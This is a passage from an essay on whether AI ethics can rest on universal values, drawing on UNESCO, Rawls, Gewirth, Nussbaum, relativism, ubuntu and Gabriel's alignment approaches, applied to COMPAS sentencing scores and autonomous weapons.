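ITU adds that terms such as "fairness" and "accountability" remain open to local interpretation, which UNESCO partly intends. Gabriela Ramos, who led its work on the recommendation, said that no single approach fits every country because societies differ in their preferences and tolerance for risk (quoted in ITEdgeNews' *UNESCO to support more than 50 countries in designing ethical AI policy* (2023)). At UNESCO's AI ethics forum in Riyadh in September 2026, the head of Saudi Arabia's AI authority, Abdullah bin Sharaf Alghamdi, likewise called for common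 principles and policies that fit each country's priorities and culture (Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026)). The recommendation limits this flexibility by saying that states should consider local customs and religious traditions fully, but with "due regard to the precedence and universality of human rights".

The United States, which produced COMPAS, REBAR and Claude, was not a UNESCO member in 2021, so it took no part in adopting the recommendation. It rejoined in 2023. It will remain a full member until it leaves again on 31 December 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. again withdraws from UNESCO, citing anti-Israel bias and "woke" causes* (2025). Nicaragua will leave on the same day in protest at a UNESCO press freedom prize for *La Prensa*, a newspaper that the Nicaraguan government had driven into exile. Membership will then fall from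 194 to 192.

When the United States decided to leave UNESCO, the White House objected to "divisive social and cultural causes", the UN's development goals and the admission of Palestine, according to UN News' *UN laments US withdrawal from its educational and cultural agency* (2025). None of these objections concerns UNESCO's AI ethics. But the United States is also about to become the first country to skip the UN's regular review of its human rights record, according to ABC News' *The US to become first nation to fully shun* (2026). Both decisions weaken any claim that governments accept a common standard. They don't affect whether the standard is valid, because if torture is wrong everywhere, a government's withdrawal from UNESCO doesn't change that.

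### The survey of 1947

UNESCO had looked for universal values once before. In 1947, while a UN commission was drafting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, UNESCO sent well over a hundred thinkers a questionnaire about the basis of rights, and dozens replied. Gandhi answered that rights come from duties well done. The philosopher Chung-Shu Lo wrote that Chinese thinkers had seldom discussed rights as such, but had long accepted that the people may overthrow an oppressive ruler. A committee of philosophers concluded that such different views could still support a common list of rights.

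Jacques Maritain, a French Catholic philosopher, introduced the published replies, *Human Rights: Comments and Interpretations* (1949). He recalled a meeting at which someone was astonished that champions of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. They replied that "we agree about the rights but on condition that no one asks us why". Maritain thought this agreement was enough for people to act together, and that they could leave the argument about the list's foundations to philosophers.

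The survey is weaker evidence of worldwide agreement than it seems. The anthropologist Mark Goodale, who collected the replies in *Letters to the Contrary* (2018), found that most came from Western Europe and North America. The commission made little use of the replies. The UN adopted the declaration in 1948 by 48 votes to none, but eight states abstained, including Saudi Arabia, South Africa and the Soviet Union. Most of Africa and much of Asia were under colonial rule and had no vote.

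The American Anthropological Association had seen this problem coming. In its *Statement on Human Rights* (1947), written largely by Melville Herskovits, it asked how the declaration could avoid being a list of Western European and American values. It made three claims:

- People develop their personalities through their culture, so respecting individuals means respecting their cultures.
- Nobody has found a scientific way to rank cultures.
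- Standards are relative to the culture they come from, so a declaration that grows out of one culture's beliefs applies less well to mankind as a whole.

Other anthropologists soon objected that this seemed to leave no ground for condemning Nazi Germany. In 1999 the association adopted a declaration in support of human rights.

### Agreement for different reasons

The American philosopher John Rawls turned Maritain's kind of agreement into a theory. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he described an overlapping consensus, in which people agree on norms but accept them for different reasons. A Catholic may oppose torture because God made every person in his image, and a utilitarian because of the suffering it causes. Rawls distinguished this from a truce, which each side keeps only while the balance of power makes it worthwhile. In an overlapping consensus, each side has moral reasons of its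 own, so it should keep to the norm even after it becomes the stronger party.

Rawls designed the idea for citizens of a single democracy. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he proposed a much shorter list of rights for relations between peoples. He thought decent societies could accept this list without being liberal. It included the right to life, freedom from slavery and the right to have like cases treated alike.

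The ban on attacking civilians is a good candidate for an overlapping consensus, since Christian, Islamic and secular writers on war have all defended versions of it. There is no such consensus on whether a machine may choose which soldier to kill. People who agree on the ban can disagree about the machine because they support the ban for different reasons. Someone who believes that dignity requires a human judgement about each victim will object to the machine, while someone who wants as few innocent deaths as possible will accept it if it makes fewer mistakes than a human would.

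Many legal traditions hold that an accused person must be able to answer the evidence, which counts against using a secret formula in court. But people who think a punishment must fit the crime will reject extra years for an offence the defendant has not committed, while those who think prison exists mainly to protect the public may accept them.

Maritain's condition that nobody ask why fails when an old norm is applied to a machine its drafters never imagined, because someone then has to ask what the norm was for. An overlapping consensus can therefore set firm limits where the reasons converge, but it cannot be expected to settle new cases.

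### The same words in 84 guidelines

People can also agree on the words for values without agreeing on what they mean. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena collected 84 sets of principles from governments, companies, professional bodies and others for *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), and recorded which values appeared in each.

| Principle | Guidelines that include it, out of 84 |
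|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 |
| Justice and fairness | 68 |
| Avoiding harm | 60 |
| Responsibility | 60 |
| Privacy | 47 |
| Dignity | 13 |
| Solidarity | 6 |

No principle appeared in all 84 guidelines. The guidelines differed on what even the common principles meant, why they mattered, whom they applied to and how to carry them out. "Fairness" could mean preventing bias, giving everyone access to the benefits of AI, or letting people challenge a decision. The guidelines also differed on whether "responsibility" for what AI does should rest only with humans.

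Northpointe and ProPublica could both have signed a guideline calling for fair risk scores and still have disagreed about COMPAS.

The collection was also unrepresentative. About 40% of the guidelines came from the United States and Britain, and no African or South American country had produced one of its own, although some took part through international organisations. UNESCO's recommendation came two years later and involved far more countries. It also gives the most prominent place to dignity, which only 13 of the guidelines mentioned. But governments that adopt the word "dignity" can still disagree about whether a drone that kills a lawful target violates it.

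### Rights from what every agent needs

Some philosophers try to prove that rights are valid, so that it would not matter how many people accepted them. The most ambitious attempt is that of the American philosopher Alan Gewirth in *Reason and Morality* (1978). He argued that anyone who acts at all must accept certain rights, on pain of contradicting herself. In outline:

1. I act for some purpose, which I regard as good at least in the sense that I want to achieve it.
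2. Whatever my purpose is, I need freedom and basic well-being to pursue it. I cannot act if someone has chained me up or killed me.
3. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
4. I must therefore claim a right to them. Otherwise I would be accepting that others may take away what I must have.
5. My reason for claiming this right is simply that I am an agent with purposes.
6. Every other agent has the same reason, so I must accept that every agent has the same right.

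The argument does not depend on any culture's beliefs, since people in every culture act for purposes. Its weakest step is the fourth, which holds that needing something commits a person to claiming a right to it. A man dying of thirst will fight for water, but he can do so without believing that he has a right to it. He might think that he and his rival are each trying to survive. Alasdair MacIntyre objected in *After Virtue* (1981) that claiming a right makes sense only where people already have social rules about rights, and that many societies have had none. Deryck Beyleveld answered dozens of objections in *The Dialectical Necessity of Morality* (1991), but most philosophers remain unconvinced by the fourth step.

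If the argument works, an agent may use force to stop an attack on someone's life, so what matters is whether the target poses such a threat. A machine that judged this more reliably than a soldier would better protect the rights of agents. Gewirth's principle would condemn sending out a weapon that often kills harmless people, but it does not obviously require a human to choose each target.

Lengthening a sentence because of a risk score looks worse, because it takes away a person's freedom for what similar people did, even though he can choose differently. Possible victims also have rights to well-being, so this argument doesn't rule out all preventive detention. But detention would require strong evidence about the particular defendant, and COMPAS's forecasts are wrong too often to provide it.

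### Rights from human capabilities

Martha Nussbaum starts from what people can do and be. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she lists ten central capabilities, including life, bodily health, practical reason, affiliation with others, play and control over one's environment. In her view, a just society brings everyone up to a minimum level of each. She wants people to have these capabilities whether or not they use them. A person who fasts for religious reasons has the capability to be well nourished, while someone who is starving does not.

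Nussbaum claims that the list is valid for everyone because a life without these capabilities would lack human dignity. She also hopes it will gain acceptance through an overlapping consensus, and she leaves each society to specify the items in its own way. The difficulty is that the list remains one philosopher's judgement, although she revised it after discussions in several countries, notably India. Amartya Sen, the economist who founded the capability approach, declined to endorse a fixed list because he thinks the public should choose and weigh capabilities through open discussion.

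Death ends every capability, whether a rifleman or a drone causes it, so most of the list applies equally to both. Affiliation is the exception because it includes being treated as a dignified being of equal worth, and someone like Heyns could argue that a target profile cannot treat anyone that way. The list does not prove this, but it gives the dignity argument a starting point. The objections about artillery and mines still apply.

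Nussbaum's approach is more helpful on sentencing. It identifies who owed what to whom, which strengthens Hellman's worry about compounding an earlier injustice. If the state owed a defendant a decent education and failed to provide it, a longer sentence based partly on his lack of schooling would count the state's failure against him.

### Relativism and "Asian values"

A relativist thinks that all such lists express the standards of the people who write them. The anthropologists' warning in 1947 was sensible, since people from a few powerful countries tend to mistake their own habits for human nature. Their argument was less sound, because the lack of a scientific way to rank cultures does not show that no norm applies to all of them. Bernard Williams pointed out in *Morality* (1972) that relativists of this kind contradict themselves. They hold that right and wrong depend on the society,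 but then conclude that it is wrong for any society to interfere with another, which is itself a norm for everyone.

David Wong defends a more careful version in *Natural Moralities* (2006). He argues that several moralities can be true, but not just any, because a morality has to make cooperation possible. Wong could accept that France and China supervise their judges differently without having to accept a court that convicts people at random.

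Governments took up the relativist case in the 1990s. Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew and Malaysia's Mahathir Mohamad argued that Asian societies put order, family and community before individual liberty, and that this had helped them prosper. In the Bangkok Declaration of March 1993, Asian governments accepted that human rights are universal but asked others to consider national and regional differences. Three months later, a world conference in Vienna accepted the request but added that states must protect human rights whatever their political, economic or cultural system. UNESCO's paragraph on local customs follows the same compromise.

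Sen replied in *Human Rights and Asian Values* (1997) that Asia, with about 60% of the world's people, has no single set of values. The Indian emperor Ashoka had edicts promoting tolerance carved in stone in the third century BC. The Mughal emperor Akbar defended religious freedom in the 1590s, while the Inquisition was still persecuting heretics in Europe. Confucius advised telling a ruler the truth even if it offends him. Among Western thinkers, Plato and Augustine valued order and discipline as much as any thinker in Asia. Sen also found little evidence that authoritarian rule had caused Asia's economic growth.

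Sen's argument is a convincing reply to Lee and Mahathir, who claimed to speak for a whole continent while limiting what its people could say. He shows that Asian traditions contain material for an overlapping consensus, but he does not show that human rights are valid. Ashoka's tolerance was an emperor's policy, and an emperor's goodwill does not give his subjects legal rights against him.

Relativism is least useful for deciding which values weapons should embody. An army usually sends an autonomous weapon against people from another society, so at least two sets of standards are involved, and a relativist cannot explain why the attacker's should prevail. Relativism is easier to apply to a court, which has one legal system, although a defendant may belong to a minority whose members never agreed to the majority's view of risk. Countries also do not divide neatly into East and West on preventive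 punishment. Singapore keeps some persistent offenders in prison for up to 20 years to protect the public, and Germany can detain dangerous offenders after they have served their sentences.

### Ubuntu and the colonial past

Other critics accept that some values are universal but object that the usual lists start from a separate individual who holds rights against everyone else. *Ubuntu* is a southern African idea often summed up in the saying that a person is a person through other persons. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz developed it in *Toward an African Moral Theory* (2007) into the principle that, roughly, an act is right if it promotes a shared life in which people identify with one another and care for one another's good, and wrong if it encourages division and ill will. In *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020), Sabelo Mhlambi applied ubuntu to AI, arguing that the field inherited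 a Western picture of a person as a rational calculator and so neglects how people depend on one another.

One passage in UNESCO's text fits this better than it fits Gewirth. It describes every human as part of "a greater whole, which thrives when all its constituent parts are enabled to thrive". The governments listed this value of interconnectedness beside individual dignity. When values conflict, the text calls for a case-by-case assessment that complies with human rights, and any limit on those rights must be lawful, reasonable, necessary and proportionate. A government that wanted to restrict one person's freedom for the community's sake would therefore have to meet a test based on individual rights.

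Ubuntu supports Heyns's conclusion about targets for a different reason. Enemies may have to live together after a war, and a soldier can spare someone, accept a surrender or later ask for forgiveness. A machine can't take part in these relationships. This is a good reason to keep people close to decisions to kill, but it is as weak as Heyns's argument when soldiers kill from a distance.

When South Africa's Constitutional Court abolished the death penalty in *S v Makwanyane* (1995), several judges appealed to ubuntu as a reason to reject vengeance. A judge who took the same view of sentencing would ask how an offender could repair the harm and return to the community. The COMPAS questionnaire also includes questions about relationships, such as whether a defendant's friends use drugs and whether a parent has been to prison. These questions are meant to assess risks and needs, but someone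 reasoning from ubuntu would object to using such ties as grounds for keeping a defendant away from his community for longer.

Metz reports three common complaints about ubuntu: that it is too vague, that it neglects individual freedom, and that it suits small traditional communities better than modern societies. His principle partly answers the first. The complaint about individual freedom is more serious for a defendant, because a frightened community might feel closest when it has locked him up. He needs an individual right to a fair hearing.

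Decolonial critics worry more about who has the power to write the list of values, and who bears the risks, than about which values are on it. In *Decolonial AI* (2020), Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac describe companies testing new systems in countries with weak legal protection before using them elsewhere. They cite Cambridge Analytica, which worked on elections in Kenya and Nigeria before it became notorious in Britain and the United States. Weapons may follow the same pattern, since the Kargu-2's reported attack on retreating soldiers took place in Libya.

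This criticism gives a reason to distrust claims of universal acceptance, but it does not answer either question by itself, because a standard can be right even if powerful people wrote it. It also suggests a practical test. An army that would not let a weapon patrol its own cities, or a company that would not accept its own algorithm's score in a trial of its executives, should have to explain why other people must be subject to it.

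### Gabriel's three ways of choosing

None of these accounts has persuaded everyone, but people are building these systems regardless. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that designers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could all regard as fair, instead of looking for the one true morality to put into AI. He proposed three ways to find such principles.

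- *Overlapping consensus.* Designers use norms that people already accept for different reasons, and human rights are the leading candidate.
- *A veil of ignorance.* Designers ask what principles people would choose if they did not know their own position in society or their own moral beliefs. This is another of Rawls's ideas.
- *Social choice.* Designers combine people's actual views by voting or some other method.

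Unlike consensus and voting, Rawls's veil of ignorance stops people favouring themselves, but it leaves open how cautious they would be. In an invented example, an army must attack enemy fighters in a town of 10,000 civilians. Soldiers would kill 20 civilians by mistake, spread evenly across the town. Autonomous weapons would kill only 12, but 10 of these would be in a district of 1,000 people, where labourers carry tools that look like rifles.

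| Risk of death | Soldiers | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Average civilian | 0.2% | 0.12% |
| Civilian in the labourers' district | 0.2% | 1% |

Someone behind the veil of ignorance would choose the machines if they wanted the best average chance, but the soldiers if they wanted the worst-off person to do as well as possible. The economist John Harsanyi defended the average and Rawls the worst-off, and their dispute is unresolved. It also applies to risk scores, because a score can reduce mistakes overall and still concentrate the remaining ones in one group.

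Laura Weidinger, Gabriel and colleagues tested the veil in experiments in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023). Across five studies, 2,508 participants imagined or played a game in which some members of a group had an advantage and an AI assistant could either raise the group's total or help whoever was worst off. Participants who did not know their own position were more likely to choose help for the worst-off. The result supports the veil as a way to reduce self-interest, but nobody in the game faced death or prison, and the participants' preference does not prove that giving priority to the worst-off is right.

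Vincent Conitzer and colleagues draw on social choice theory in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024). They argue that developers who train models on people's ratings are already combining opinions, often without noticing that they have picked a voting rule. They want developers to decide openly who gives the ratings and how to count them. That would be an improvement, but it would not protect a minority that loses a fair count. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Taylor Sorensen and colleagues suggest that a model could instead present the range of reasonable answers or adapt to each user's values. This suits a chatbot asked about euthanasia, but a weapon has to either fire or hold fire, and a court has to impose one sentence.

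*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton, rejects preferences as the target of alignment. It argues that an AI system should follow standards appropriate to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in that role should negotiate them. This approach suits weapons and decision systems better than a single list of values for all machines, because a sentencing tool and a weapon serve different purposes and harm different people when they fail. A state could bring defendants, victims, judges and the public together to decide how courts may use a sentencing tool's scores, but an army cannot easily consult the people its weapons will attack. The nearest substitute is a treaty that governments negotiate before they know which of them will be attacked.
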